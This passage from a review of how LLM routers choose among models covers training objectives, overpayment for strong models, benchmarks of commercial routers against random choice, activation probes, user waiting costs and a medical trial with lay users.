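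| Method | $\lambda = 0$ | $\lambda = 200$ | $\lambda = 600$ | $\lambda = 1000$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on squared error | 83.54 | 72.42 | 61.37 | 54.56 |
| Trained on regret | 84.97 | 73.89 | 64.03 | 56.95 |
| Separate estimates from similar prompts | 84.52 | 71.34 | 61.77 | 56.99 |

Training on regret instead of squared error added 1.4 to 2.7 points. The simple lookup method was almost as good as training on regret at $\lambda = 0$ and equally good at $\lambda = 1000$, but more than 2 points behind in between. Correcting for the bias that earlier choices of model introduced into the logs helped much more. A router without this correction scored only 66.88 at $\lambda = 0$. A team with biased logs should probably make this correction first.

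RLCascadeRouter uses reinforcement learning to learn which model to call and when to stop, without estimating answer quality. Its reward combines the final answer's score and the total cost. With cost ignored, it averaged 68.8% on ten benchmarks, compared with 67.8% for the best rival router and 65.1% for GPT-5 alone. The two routers differ in many ways besides their training objective, so the objective may not explain the 1-point gain.

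A more informative test changed only the stopping rule. Replacing the learned rule with a threshold on a separate estimate of answer quality lowered the average score by 1.1 points, but also cut the cost by a quarter. When the reward weighted performance and cost equally, the learned rule scored 0.7 points higher and cost about 2% more. When the reward put even more weight on cost, the two versions were identical because neither called a second model.

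These gains are modest and may be hard to increase. *The Routing Plateau* (2026) found that leading routers can disagree on up to 70% of requests while their accuracies typically differ by only 0.3 to 0.6 points, because each router wins about as many of the disputed requests as it loses. A new training objective could therefore change most of a router's choices but barely improve its results.

There is also a theoretical case for ordinary prediction. *Fast Rates for Contextual Linear Optimization* (Hu, Kallus and Mao, 2020) proves that, for a broad class of decisions, regret falls faster with more data when one trains a predictor separately than when one trains directly on decisions. The result surprised Hu, Kallus and Mao because training on decisions targets regret itself. One intuition is that a record of the best choice doesn't show how much better it was, while a predictor learns from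 the size of every difference. *CARROT* (2025) proves a related result for routers. Under certain conditions, estimating each model's quality and cost and then comparing them uses a given amount of data as well as any method can in the worst case.

### Paying for the strongest model

Several models can handle many requests well, so a router that always picks the model with the highest predicted quality may pay for the most expensive one when a cheaper one would do. *When LLM Routers Overpay* (Lai, Chen and Ye, 2026) found this in several existing routers. Each router picked the model with the highest predicted quality within a budget per request. On RouterBench, as the budget grew, several routers sent almost every request to GPT-4, the strongest of 11 models. An ideal router, with access to all the outcomes and choosing the cheaper model in a tie, would have used GPT-4 for less than 20%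 of requests. On 94.7% of the requests, at least two models with different prices gave equally good results.

The November 2026 revision of this work finds that small prediction errors that flip the order of nearly tied models don't fully explain a router's bad choices. An earlier account, summarised in *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference*, had blamed those errors. When Lai and colleagues added random errors with no preferred direction to the models' scores, the more expensive of two equally good models won about half the time. When they also gave a small fixed bonus to models that had done better in the training data, the expensive model won 68% to 79% of the time, depending on the benchmark. When they assigned the same bonuses to models at random, the figure returned to about 50%.

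Trained routers show a similar bias toward the expensive model. In a router trained to predict quality, the expensive model won 97.6% of ties. Each score can be split into the model's average over all requests and a part specific to the request. The expensive model won 98.6% of ties on the averages alone and 46.0% on the request-specific parts alone.

Accurate predictions alone can make a router favor an expensive model too often. Suppose an expensive model and a cheap one are both right on 75% of requests, only the expensive one is right on 15%, only the cheap one on 5%, and neither on the remaining 5%. If a router cannot tell these requests apart, the best it can do is predict a 90% chance of success for the expensive model and 80% for the cheap one on every request. Those predictions are perfectly calibrated, but a router that picks the model with the higher prediction will always use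 the expensive one, even though the cheap one would have done just as well on 80% of requests.

Some of this overpayment is unavoidable because no real router knows the outcomes in advance. Always using the cheap model would save money but lower accuracy by 10 points. Lai and colleagues found that removing the models' averages often led to worse answers, because the averages contain information about which model is better.

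Their remedy, EquiRouter, learns to rank models. If one model's answer to a training request is clearly better than another's, the better model should rank higher. If the answers are equally good, or nearly so, the cheaper model should. For each pair in which model $i$ should rank above model $j$, training reduces

$$\ln\left(1 + e^{-(s_i - s_j)}\right)$$

where $s_i$ and $s_j$ are the router's scores. This penalty depends only on the difference between the scores, so an error that both share doesn't matter. EquiRouter also keeps an ordinary squared-error term for predicting quality.

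The table shows how much each router had to spend to match the quality of the strongest single model, as a percentage of the cost of using that model for every query. The MixInstruct and RouterEval benchmarks lack reliable prices, so their figures use model size instead.

| Benchmark | EquiRouter | EquiRouter without the price rule for ties | Best other router |
|---|---|---|---|
| RouterBench | 89.1% | 89.3% | 97.5% |
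| MMR-Bench | 87.8% | 88.8% | 99.0% |
| MixInstruct | 95.2% | 96.7% | 96.5% |
| RouterEval | 77.8% | 78.8% | 87.2% |

EquiRouter was 1.3% to 11.2% cheaper than the best alternative, with about the same peak quality. But the rule that prefers cheaper models in ties contributed only 0.2 percentage points on RouterBench, so most of the saving there must come from other parts of the design, such as learning from comparisons and representing each request together with each model. The rule would probably have saved more if a preference for expensive models in ties were the main source of waste. It may save more at quality levels below the strongest model's, which this measure leaves out.

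The measure also counts even a tiny shortfall as a failure. Without the ranking objective, the router never matched the strongest model on three of the four benchmarks, but on RouterBench it missed by only about 0.05 percentage points, a gap that a user would not notice.

### When one label dominates

Garg and Sagtani found the opposite failure in routers that almost never used a larger model. They labelled each request with the smallest of their four Gemma 4 models that earned full marks from the judge. They then trained routers to predict the label using cross-entropy, the same loss developers use for language models. The smallest of the four models was the label for 79.3% of the 12,000 training requests.

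Two of the three routers never correctly chose a model larger than the smallest. The third, a small language model that read the full request, correctly routed 3.6% of the requests that needed the second-largest model and none that needed any other larger model. All three had an accuracy of about 79.3%, the same as always choosing the smallest model. The errors were 621 requests sent to a model that was too small and one sent to a model that was larger than necessary. Replacing the inputs with random numbers, or shuffling the labels, gave the same accuracy.

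The routers' probabilities may have been reasonable. The simplest router's probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by only about 1 percentage point on average. If a request contains no useful clues, the prediction with the lowest cross-entropy gives the smallest model a probability of 79.3%, so a router that picks the most likely label always picks the smallest model. A larger model becomes the more likely choice only if the request contains evidence at least 3.8 times as common among requests that need a larger model as among those that don't.

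As in the mushroom example, the most likely option is not always the best choice. Suppose a correct answer is worth 20 cents to the user and a larger model costs 2 cents more. Using the larger model pays off if there is more than a 10% chance that it will turn a wrong answer into a right one. If that chance is 20.7%, the router should send every request to the larger model, even though the smallest model is usually good enough. If the larger model costs 6 cents more, the threshold rises to 30% and the router should never use it.

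Garg and Sagtani gave rare labels more weight in training so that all four labels counted equally. The router then correctly labeled 47% of the requests that needed only the smallest model, 13% and 9% of those that needed the two middle models, and 55% of those that needed the largest. Its overall label accuracy fell to 41.6%. They take this as evidence that a router can learn the task with a better objective.

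But the evidence is weak. Those four success rates average 31%, and a router that ignored the request would average 25%. Balancing the labels stopped the router from always giving the same answer, but it could not add information that the inputs lacked. It also makes the router behave as if every model were needed equally often, which is right only if mistakes on requests that need the rarer models do enough extra harm to offset the imbalance. These figures count matching labels, so they do not measure whether users would get better answers for their money.

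Some routers overuse the strongest model and others the smallest, and the same lack of information can explain both. A router that learns little from a request relies on what is typical across requests. If it predicts each model's quality, it favors the strongest model, which has the highest average, whereas a router that predicts the smallest adequate model favors the smallest one because that is the most common label.

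### Reusing estimates when prices change

*Rethinking Predictive Modeling for LLM Routing* (2025) distinguishes routers that learn to name the best model from routers that estimate each model's score and cost and then compare them. Separate estimates have a practical advantage that a test with fixed prices cannot measure. Take a user for whom a correct answer is worth 40 cents:

| | Chance of a correct answer | Price | Expected value after cost |
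|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 4 cents | 32.0 cents |
| Model B | 84% | 1 cent | 32.6 cents |
| Model A after a price cut | 90% | 2 cents | 34.0 cents |

The router should pick B before the price cut and A afterwards. With separate estimates, the developer only has to change one number, whereas a router that has only learned to answer "B" needs retraining. *CARROT* estimates quality and cost once and can then apply any weighting of the two. Separate estimates also make the imbalance problem easier to handle, because the developer can apply the right threshold to the probabilities without rebalancing the training data.

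Routers trained on decisions can recover some of this flexibility. Tsiourvas and colleagues call it impractical to maintain a separate router for every $\lambda$, so they combine two routers trained at neighbouring values. At values of $\lambda$ that neither router was trained on, the combination scored at most about half a point less than a router trained for that value. But $\lambda$ changes the weight of all costs together, so this method can't adjust for a price cut to one model. EquiRouter can apply the same ranking to any budget, but if two models swapped places in price, the ties in its training data would favour the one that is now more expensive.

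Routing is harder when the models are new. Huang and colleagues replaced the three models that RLCascadeRouter used most with three it had never seen, and gave it only written descriptions of them. It averaged 54.0%, compared with 60.6% after retraining. A system with separate estimates would also need some results from the new models, but it could keep its estimates for the old ones. In the main cost comparison, RLCascadeRouter also needed a separately trained policy for each of 21 weightings of performance and cost.

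Developers can combine the two approaches. *A Note on Task-Aware Loss via Reweighing Prediction Loss by Decision-Regret* (2022) keeps the predictions but gives their errors more weight when they lead to worse decisions. A router trained this way would still produce an estimate for each model, but its training would emphasize the requests where a mistake does more harm. But its estimates would depend partly on the prices used in training, so a large price change could still be a reason to retrain it.

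## Does routing on predicted correctness solve the problem?

Routing on predicted correctness solves part of the problem, because correctness is closer than loss to what users want. But the router still has to predict from the request which models will answer correctly, and many routers seem to do little more than sort requests by topic. In a large 2026 test of commercial routers, none did better than a random choice between two well-chosen models at the same cost. Studies that report large savings mostly used more varied models, weaker baselines, or test questions that closely resembled the training data.

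### Accuracy minus cost

Most of these routers use some version of the same rule. For request $j$, the router predicts the probability $\hat q_{ij}$ that model $i$ will answer correctly and the cost $\hat c_{ij}$ of the answer. It then chooses

$$\arg\max_i\; \hat q_{ij} - \lambda\,\hat c_{ij}$$

Tryage's rule has the same form but uses loss instead of correctness. The weight $\lambda$ is easier to set with correctness, because a user can say roughly what a correct answer is worth to her. If it is worth 20 cents, $\lambda$ is 0.05 for each cent of cost. Wang, White and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided* that, if the predictions are accurate, routing on correctness with this rule gets the most correct answers from a given average budget.

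With only two models, the router uses the stronger one when the predicted gain in accuracy is more than $\lambda$ times the extra cost.

### Learning from people's votes

An early and influential router of this kind predicts which answer people would prefer. *RouteLLM* (Ong, Almahairi and colleagues, 2024) starts from 80,000 comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a website where users read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. On average, each pair of models appeared in fewer than 0.1% of these comparisons, so the researchers sorted the models into ten tiers, called the top two tiers strong and the third weak, and trained routers to predict the probability that a strong model would win. A request goes to the strong model if this probability reaches a threshold $\alpha$. The routers are trained with log loss too, but on vote outcomes instead of text.

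Ong and colleagues then routed between GPT-4 and Mixtral 8x7B, an open model that cost about a hundredth as much per token. The table shows the share of requests that had to go to GPT-4 to close half the quality gap between the two models.

| Test | Random choice | Best router, votes only | Best router, extra training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT Bench (open-ended questions) | 49% | 25% | 13% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 50% | 45% | 35% |
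| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 50% | 54% | 34% |

On MT Bench, the best router needed 3.66 times fewer calls to GPT-4 than random routing. The same routers also worked well there with two newer pairs of models, without retraining. But routers trained only on votes were close to random on the exam questions (MMLU) and the mathematics questions, which were unlike most Chatbot Arena requests. The data added to the votes for MMLU was only about 1,500 questions with known answers, less than 2% of the training set. For MT Bench and the mathematics questions, it was about 120,000 comparisons judged by GPT-4. A language model also grades MT Bench, so some of the gain there may come from the router learning how such judges grade.

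### Routing by topic

RouteLLM's routers seem to have learned which topics usually need a strong model, but much less about which individual requests need one. Kassem, Schölkopf and Jin (2025), in *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?*, gave them easy questions that a weak model could answer as well as a strong one, such as sums with a single operation. They also tested two routers that Amazon sells, each of which chooses between two models from the same developer. The table shows the percentage of requests that each router sent to its stronger model, with writing requests from MT Bench for comparison.

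| Router | Simple code | Easy coding puzzles | Simple sums | Translation | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RouteLLM, matrix factorisation | 100 | 99.8 | 100 | 100 | 20 |
| RouteLLM, BERT | 100 | 100 | 98 | 94 | 45 |
| RouteLLM, Llama 3 8B | 92 | 100 | 100 | 98 | 55 |
| Amazon, Meta models | 32 | 24 | 70 | 65 | 75 |
| Amazon, Anthropic models | 30 | 7 | 64 | 80 | 70 |

Adding mathematical or coding keywords to requests about other subjects switched an average of 98% of them from the weak model to the strong one. The threshold also seemed to move whole topics at once. When Kassem and colleagues raised it from 0.6 to 0.8, the share of MT Bench mathematics questions sent to the strong model fell from 100% to 0%. The main results used one default threshold, and a different one would have given different percentages. Amazon's routers did much better on code but still sent most of the simple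 sums to the stronger model.

A request's topic is a reasonable basis for routing when nothing better is available, since strong models help more with mathematics than with small talk. But routing by topic wastes money when easy and hard requests share a topic, because someone who asks for 15% of 80 pays for the same model as someone who needs help with a proof.

### Commercial routers against random choice

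Wang and colleagues at the company Fastino Labs tested six commercial routers in August 2026. Several routers let the customer choose a setting, such as low cost or high quality, so the researchers tested 14 settings in total. The 800 test questions came from benchmarks in eight categories, including coding, mathematics, office work and tool use. The researchers recorded which model each router picked, then ran that model themselves so they could measure all costs and scores the same way. They also ran their own set of 26 models on the questions.

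The baseline sends a fixed share of questions, chosen at random, to a strong model and the rest to a cheap one. Suppose the cheap model is right 80% of the time at $10 per thousand questions, and the strong one 90% of the time at $110. Sending 30% of questions to the strong model then gives 83% accuracy for $40 per thousand. A router that also costs $40 is useful only if it scores above 83%.

The main baseline chose randomly between Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Opus 5, in proportions that made it cost the same as the router it was compared with. Some routers did not yet offer Gemini 3.7 Flash, so Wang and colleagues also used an older pair, GPT 5.6 Luna and GPT 5.6 Sol. Differences are in percentage points, and a negative difference means the router did worse than random choice.

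| Router | Settings | Accuracy | Difference, main pair | Difference, older pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter | 6 | 72.5% to 79.8% | −8.8 to −2.0 | −6.1 to −1.0 |
| Microsoft Azure | 2 | 72.8% to 79.3% | −8.4 to −2.2 | −5.1 to −1.3 |
| Not Diamond | 2 | 72.5% to 77.2% | −8.8 to −4.1 | −6.0 to −1.6 |
| vLLM Semantic Router | 1 | 80.9% | −1.0 | +0.1 |
| Nadir | 2 | 80.6% to 81.1% | −1.8 to −1.4 | −0.1 to +0.4 |
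| Orca | 1 | 71.0% | −10.5 | −8.0 |

No router beat the main pair. The vLLM router came closest, falling short by 1.0 point, which is within the margin of error of 1.8. It was also the only router the researchers had fitted to their own training questions. When they compared each router with the pair that matched the models it offered, five of the 14 settings were within the margin of error of random choice and the other nine were clearly worse.

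The random baseline is stronger than its name suggests, because somebody had already done the hard part by choosing two excellent models. Gemini 3.7 Flash was only 1.6 points less accurate than Opus 5 and cost 96% less. Most of the routers spread requests over models that were worse value, and Orca used 96 different models. A router could identify every difficult request and still lose to the baseline if it sent those requests to the wrong models. Wang and colleagues also think the choice of models is the more likely cause. In their data, a router given the true difficulty of each request never gained more than 1 point from choosing among more than two models.

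The study also doesn't cleanly test the accuracy-minus-cost rule. OpenRouter's routers choose models that are popular for the type of task, and the vLLM router picks the most accurate model in each category regardless of cost. The results are therefore stronger evidence about these products than about routing on predicted correctness. The test questions were also all in English and taken from benchmarks, and each model answered each question only once.

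Wang and colleagues built their own router, which estimates a question's difficulty and sends harder questions to Opus 5. On question categories left out of its training, it scored 0.2 to 0.7 points below choosing between the two models at random. Even a version that knew every question's true difficulty scored within 0.2 points of random choice, because the two models' scores were so close. A company has little to gain from publishing such a result, so the study is less likely to be disguised marketing.

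### Why the hardest questions come last

When the cheap model was much weaker (gpt-oss-20b at its lowest reasoning setting), routing had far more room to help. Yet the version given every question's true difficulty now did 1.9 to 6.4 points worse than random choice. Sending the hardest questions to the strongest model is a poor way to get more correct answers for the money.

The Rasch model, the simplest form of item response theory, explains part of this. It gives each model an ability $\theta$ and each question a difficulty $d$, and the probability of a correct answer is

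$$\sigma(\theta - d) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - d)}}$$

If the strong model has ability $\theta_1$ and the weak one $\theta_2$, using the strong model raises the chance of a correct answer by

$$\sigma(\theta_1 - d) - \sigma(\theta_2 - d)$$

This gain is largest at $d = (\theta_1 + \theta_2)/2$, halfway between the two abilities. The table uses abilities of 2 and 0.

| Difficulty | Weak model correct | Strong model correct | Gain |
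|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 95% | 99% | 4 points |
| −1 | 73% | 95% | 22 points |
| 1 | 27% | 73% | 46 points |
| 3 | 5% | 27% | 22 points |
| 5 | 1% | 5% | 4 points |

The strong model helps as little with the hardest questions here as with the easiest, because both models usually fail the hardest ones. Wang and colleagues saw the same thing in practice when they ranked their questions by difficulty. Sending the second-hardest fifth to Opus 5 gave an accuracy 6.3 points higher than sending the hardest fifth.

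The length of the answer matters as well, because providers charge by the token. Suppose a strong model costs 2 cents per thousand tokens and needs 100 tokens for a short factual question and 2,000 for a program. The answers cost 0.2 cents and 4 cents. If the strong model raises the chance of success by 20 percentage points on the factual question and 30 on the program, spending 4 cents on it yields, on average, either 4 extra correct facts or 0.3 extra correct programs. A router designed to get as many correct answers as possible for a given budget will use the strong model for the facts.

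This effect was very large in the experiment. Sending Opus 5 the fifth of questions with the shortest answers was only 1.6 points less accurate than sending it the hardest fifth, and cost 1.5% as much. Five of the 14 commercial settings tended to pick cheaper models for questions that need longer answers, although those questions are usually harder. Routing on predictions of both quality and answer length, as CARROT does, directly favors this choice.

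Wang and colleagues regard both habits as faults in the objective. They want a router to send very hard questions to the strong model even when it will probably fail, because they believe users would want the better model to try. They call this a judgement and invite readers who disagree to ignore it. Their view seems right for a draft contract, where a better attempt is useful even if it isn't perfect, and wrong for a puzzle with one answer. To prevent the bias towards short answers, they use each model's average cost per question instead of the actual cost of each answer. But short answers are cheaper. If they are also worth less, it would be more direct to give a correct program more value than a correct fact.

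Across the 14 settings, the rank correlation between a question's difficulty and the strength of the chosen model was never above 0.20. The routers' choices could still have depended on difficulty. A router that sent only the middle fifth of questions by difficulty to a strong model would have a correlation of zero, yet be close to optimal under the Rasch model. But such a router should also have had high accuracy, at least with a good choice of models.

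*RouterArena* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), however, offers weak evidence that some routers recognise difficulty. It compared 12 routers on about 8,400 questions and found that several, including Azure's and Not Diamond's, spent much more on hard questions than on easy ones. The evidence is weak because harder questions also tend to need longer answers, which would raise the cost even if a router always chose the same model. It also found that routers often miss cases where a small model would be enough, and that commercial routers do not reliably beat academic ones.

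### Predicting success from a model's own activations

The most encouraging results come from routers that use the models' internal activations. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) gave each model a problem and recorded its activations just before it began to answer. For each model, they trained a linear classifier, called a probe, to predict from these activations whether the model's most common answer over five attempts would be correct. The router then applied the accuracy-minus-cost rule to the probes' predictions to choose among two 7-billion-parameter models and gpt-oss-20b at three reasoning settings.

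On MATH, a set of competition problems, the router scored 92.1% for $12.56. The most accurate single option, gpt-oss-20b with high reasoning, scored 92.0% for $40.00, so the router saved about 70%. But most of that saving did not require a router, because the same model with medium reasoning scored 91.4% for $11.78.

The random baseline in this study picked evenly among all five options, including the bad ones, and scored 88.7% for $15.76. The stricter baseline from the commercial test would mix only the two best options at a given price. Calculating it from the published figures gives this comparison:

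| Cost | Router | Random mix of two options | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5.56 | 89.2% | 87.6% | +1.6 |
| $12.56 | 92.1% | 91.4% | +0.7 |
| $20.46 | 92.8% | 91.6% | +1.2 |
| $26.18 | 93.1% | 91.7% | +1.4 |

The advantage is small but consistent, and with 5,000 test problems it is probably not luck. At the highest budget, the router was also more accurate than any single option. On GSM8K, the router cost slightly more than a cheap mathematics model and only matched its score. On AIME 2025, a harder competition, it matched the best option at about 35% lower cost, but that test had only 30 problems.

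Each probe was trained on problems of the same kind as the test problems, and probes trained on one benchmark often did worse on another. The probes also became less reliable as the model reasoned for longer. On nearly 3,000 problems from another mathematics competition, the chance that a probe gave a higher score to a problem the model solved than to one it failed fell from 79% with low reasoning to 74% with medium and 69% with high. Guessing would give 50%. This makes routing between current models harder, because many of them reason at length.

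Activations aren't available for closed models, and every model in the pool has to read the request. But reading a request takes much less compute than answering it, and Lugoloobi and colleagues found that accounting for it changed the results very little. They also found that how hard a problem is for humans is a poor substitute for the model's chance of solving it. The activations predicted how hard students find a problem better than they predicted whether the model would fail, and the two kinds of difficulty differed more when the model reasoned more.

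### Large gains on LLMRouterBench

RLCascadeRouter, which can call up to three models before answering, has a much larger advantage over random choice. Huang and colleagues tested it on LLMRouterBench, a collection of recorded answers from 13 models to ten benchmarks. At an average score of about 67%, it cost 21% less than Avengers-Pro, the best rival router, and at about 59% it cost 34% less. One version scored 67.3%, 2.2 points better than GPT-5 alone, and cost 32% less. For the same cost as that version, a random mix of GPT-5 and the much cheaper Qwen3-235B would have averaged about 61.6%.

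The baseline therefore doesn't explain why this result is so much better than those of the commercial routers, but the models in the pool probably do. GPT-5 had the best average but solved only 16% of the software engineering tasks, while Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 36%. The cheap Qwen model beat GPT-5 on three of the ten benchmarks, two of them by at least 6 points. A router can gain a lot from such differences by recognising the type of task. Wang and colleagues found little specialisation among their newer models, although routing by the source of a question beat routing by difficulty on an older and more varied set.

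RLCascadeRouter also had advantages that a real service might lack. Its training questions came from the same ten benchmarks as the test questions, and its inputs included a label for the benchmark. A table that named, in hindsight, the best model for each benchmark would have averaged 69.1%, slightly more than the router's best score of 68.8%, although the table could not adjust to a budget. Most of the router's gain in accuracy could therefore have come from identifying which benchmark a question belonged to. On factual questions and tool use, however, the router beat every individual model by more than 4 points, probably because it could try another model after receiving the first one's answer.

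In several of these studies, routers did better on familiar questions. RouteLLM improved on exam questions once it had trained on some, and the vLLM router, fitted to the researchers' own training questions, came closest to random choice in the commercial test. But adding more data of the same kind soon stops helping. *The Routing Plateau* gave eight routers more than ten times as many training questions, larger text encoders and more thorough training, which together raised accuracy by only 1.24 points on average. The paper suggests letting routers see the beginning of each model's answer, since the text of a request seems to contain too little information.

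### What correctness repairs

Routing on correctness instead of loss removes several problems that come from scoring text. An answer can read "12" or "twelve", and how a model splits it into tokens no longer matters. An answer with the wrong drug name counts as wrong, however well the model predicted the other tokens. The router's developer can also include closed models, because grading an answer doesn't require the model's probabilities.

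Predicting correctness does not give the router more information about the request. Small prediction errors can still reverse the choice between two nearly tied models, as in the earlier example of stopping or continuing. The rule also treats all correct answers as equally valuable and all wrong answers as equally harmless. It leaves out how long the user waits and what kind of answer she prefers.

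A router trained to predict people's votes needs no answer key, but it can learn behavior its developer would not want. When Kassem and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests to RouteLLM's routers, two of the three sent at least 92% of them to the weaker model, Mistral 7B. Mistral 7B complied with every request, while GPT-4o refused them all when they were plainly worded. The votes may partly explain this routing, since people who ask for something harmful are unlikely to vote for a refusal.

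## What do users need that neither loss nor accuracy records?

Users need answers that arrive soon enough to be worth the wait and that they can understand and act on. Loss and accuracy don't measure this because they score a model working alone on text or questions that somebody else prepared. Signals from users, such as votes and follow-up messages, capture some of this, but they mostly show what people like at the time, which can differ from what helps them later.

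### Accuracy minus waiting

Mahmood (2026), in *Routing, Cascades, and User Choice for LLMs*, models a subscriber who pays a fixed fee, so each request costs her only time. Suppose a correct answer is worth $V$ to her, model $i$ succeeds with probability $p_i$, and waiting for its answer costs her $t_i$. The net value of one attempt is

$$\xi_i = V p_i - t_i$$

A translator working on a contract and an interpreter in a live meeting both ask for a translation of the same sentence. A fast model answers in 3 seconds and is right 80% of the time, while a reasoning model takes a minute and is right 95% of the time. For the translator, a correct translation is worth $10 and a minute costs 50 cents. For the interpreter, a correct translation is worth $2 and a minute of silence costs $3.

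| | Net value of the fast model | Net value of the reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| Translator | $7.98 | $9.00 |
| Interpreter | $1.45 | −$1.10 |

The more accurate model is the better choice for the translator, but for the interpreter, using it is worse than getting no answer. Both typed the same sentence, so a router that uses only the request's text would treat them alike. Mahmood recommends that routers estimate what each task is worth to the user as well as each model's chance of success. This is hard because users rarely say how much they need an answer or how long they can wait.

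A user who gets a wrong answer can also ask again. In Mahmood's model, every attempt with a given model has the same chance of success, whatever happened before. If one attempt has a positive net value, the user keeps asking until she succeeds, because after a failure she is back where she started. If the net value is negative, she gives up after the first failure. A user who persists needs $1/p_i$ attempts on average, so her expected value is

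$$V - \frac{t_i}{p_i}$$

The value of success is now the same for both models, so the translator should prefer the one with the shorter total wait. She can expect $9.97 from the fast model and $9.47 from the reasoning model, which reverses her earlier choice.

However, this assumes that she recognises a wrong translation at once. If she has to check every attempt, the checking time adds to the wait, and the reasoning model is better again once a check takes more than about five minutes. A model that lacks the knowledge to answer will probably fail again, which is another reason to start with the more accurate model.

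### When the provider prefers a different model

Mahmood's provider pays a computing cost $c_i$ for each attempt and a penalty $P$ for each task that a user abandons, because she may cancel her subscription. If both models are worth the wait, the user never leaves, and the provider minimises its cost per solved task, $c_i/p_i$. The user wants the shortest wait per solved task, $t_i/p_i$. These can favour different models:

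| | Fast model | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 30% | 90% |
| Provider's cost per attempt | 1 cent | 10 cents |
| Wait per attempt | 20 seconds | 40 seconds |
| Provider's cost per solved task | 3.3 cents | 11.1 cents |
| Wait per solved task | 67 seconds | 44 seconds |

The provider uses the fast model here, although the user would save time with the reasoning model.

The conflict can be worse when only the reasoning model is worth the wait. The user then puts up with the fast model only if the provider is likely enough to pass her on to the reasoning model after a failure. The lowest probability that keeps her from leaving is

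$$s_0 = \frac{-\xi_1}{\xi_2/p_2 - \xi_1}$$

where model 1 is the fast one. Suppose a proof is worth $10 to a student. The fast model finds it 5% of the time and costs her $1 in waiting, while the reasoning model finds it 60% of the time and costs her $3. The net values are −$0.50 and $3.00, so $s_0$ is about 9%.

Suppose the fast model costs the provider 1 cent per attempt and the reasoning model costs 15 cents. If losing a task costs the provider more than about 23 cents, its cheapest policy is to start the student on the fast model and pass her on to the reasoning model after only 9% of failures. She would gain $5 on average by going straight to the reasoning model, but she loses 50 cents under this policy. If losing a task costs the provider less than that threshold, it never passes her on, and she gives up after the first failure. A user like the interpreter, by contrast, may leave if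 the provider is too likely to pass her on to the slow model.

Mahmood also finds that a provider may gain by making its models slower if the penalty for losing a task is below the cost of solving one (3.3 cents in the table). Users then give up sooner, and the provider saves the cost of further attempts. With a fixed subscription price, the delay works like a hidden price increase. Mahmood suggests that users can discourage this by cancelling readily, and providers can prevent it by offering guarantees or letting users choose the model.

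These results are theoretical and are not evidence that any company slows its models on purpose. The theoretical setting has one provider, two language models, and users who know the routing policy, which real services rarely disclose.

### A medical trial with real users

A user also has to give the model the relevant information and then make sense of the reply. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a preregistered randomised trial with 1,298 UK adults. Three doctors wrote ten everyday medical scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. Participants imagined themselves in a scenario, chose a course of action and named the conditions they had considered.

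The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups each used a different model, either GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+, which searches the web before answering. The control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website. Each group supplied 600 responses between August and October 2024. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

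| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone chose the right action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model named one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant named one in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

Participants who used a model chose the right action less than 44.2% of the time, no better than the control group. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of participants who used a model.

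Information got lost in both directions between participants and models. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out important symptoms, and only seven of those participants mentioned more later. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were right. In participants' final answers, 38.7% of the conditions were right, so people were hardly better than chance at picking out the good suggestions. The models were also inconsistent. Two participants described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, but one got advice to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

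Standard tests would not have predicted these results. On medical exam questions about the same conditions, models sometimes scored above 80% where participants using them scored below 20%. Bean and colleagues also had GPT-4o play the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, but their scores on each scenario were unrelated to those of real people. A router trained on exam accuracy would therefore learn little about which model helps patients most. Command R+ was the worst of the three models at naming conditions on its own and the best in conversation, although the margins of error, about 6 points each, overlap.

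The trial may exaggerate the gap. Participants were paid £2.25 to act out a scenario, so they had less reason to be careful than someone who is really ill. An answer counted as correct if any condition it listed matched, which favours longer lists, and participants listed only 1.33 conditions on average. The models are also old by now, and nobody seems to have repeated the trial with newer ones, which may be better at asking about symptoms that users leave out.

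Later studies have mostly tested chatbots on written cases. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a study in which ChatGPT Health, the part of ChatGPT for medical questions, advised too little urgency in 51.6% of clear emergencies and too much in 64.8% of cases that people could have managed at home. These are failures of the tool itself, so the study does not replicate the trial. *CARE-Bench* also cites a 2026 poll in which 32% of US adults said they had used chatbots for health information in the past year.

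*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) notes that in the ChatGPT Health study, the advice in borderline cases often changed, mostly towards less urgent care, when the case mentioned friends or family playing down the symptoms. The paper argues that patients need help before they have a well-formed question, which doctors give when they take a history. In a classic study of 80 new outpatients, the diagnosis after the referral letter and history matched the final one in 66 cases. A model that receives a complete written case never has to take a history. A test that marks only the first reply would give a model no credit for answering a vague message about a headache by asking whether it had started suddenly.

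Users with medical training can benefit much more. In a randomised trial of 68 medical students, *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* found that students with a language model chose the correct diagnosis 77.5% of the time, against 32.4% without one. The students probably knew better how to use the model's suggestions, but their cases were also harder. In one case, 85.3% of the students with a model got the diagnosis right and none of the others did. Bean and colleagues, by contrast, used common conditions, which people can often find with a search engine.

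### Votes and confidence

An alternative to testing models alone is to ask users which answers they prefer. RouteLLM trained its routers on such preferences, and Lai, Hu and Ye (2026), in *RouteJudge*, use them to evaluate routers. They argue that a router can pick the model with the best benchmark score and still give people answers they don't want, since valid answers can differ in tone, detail or structure.

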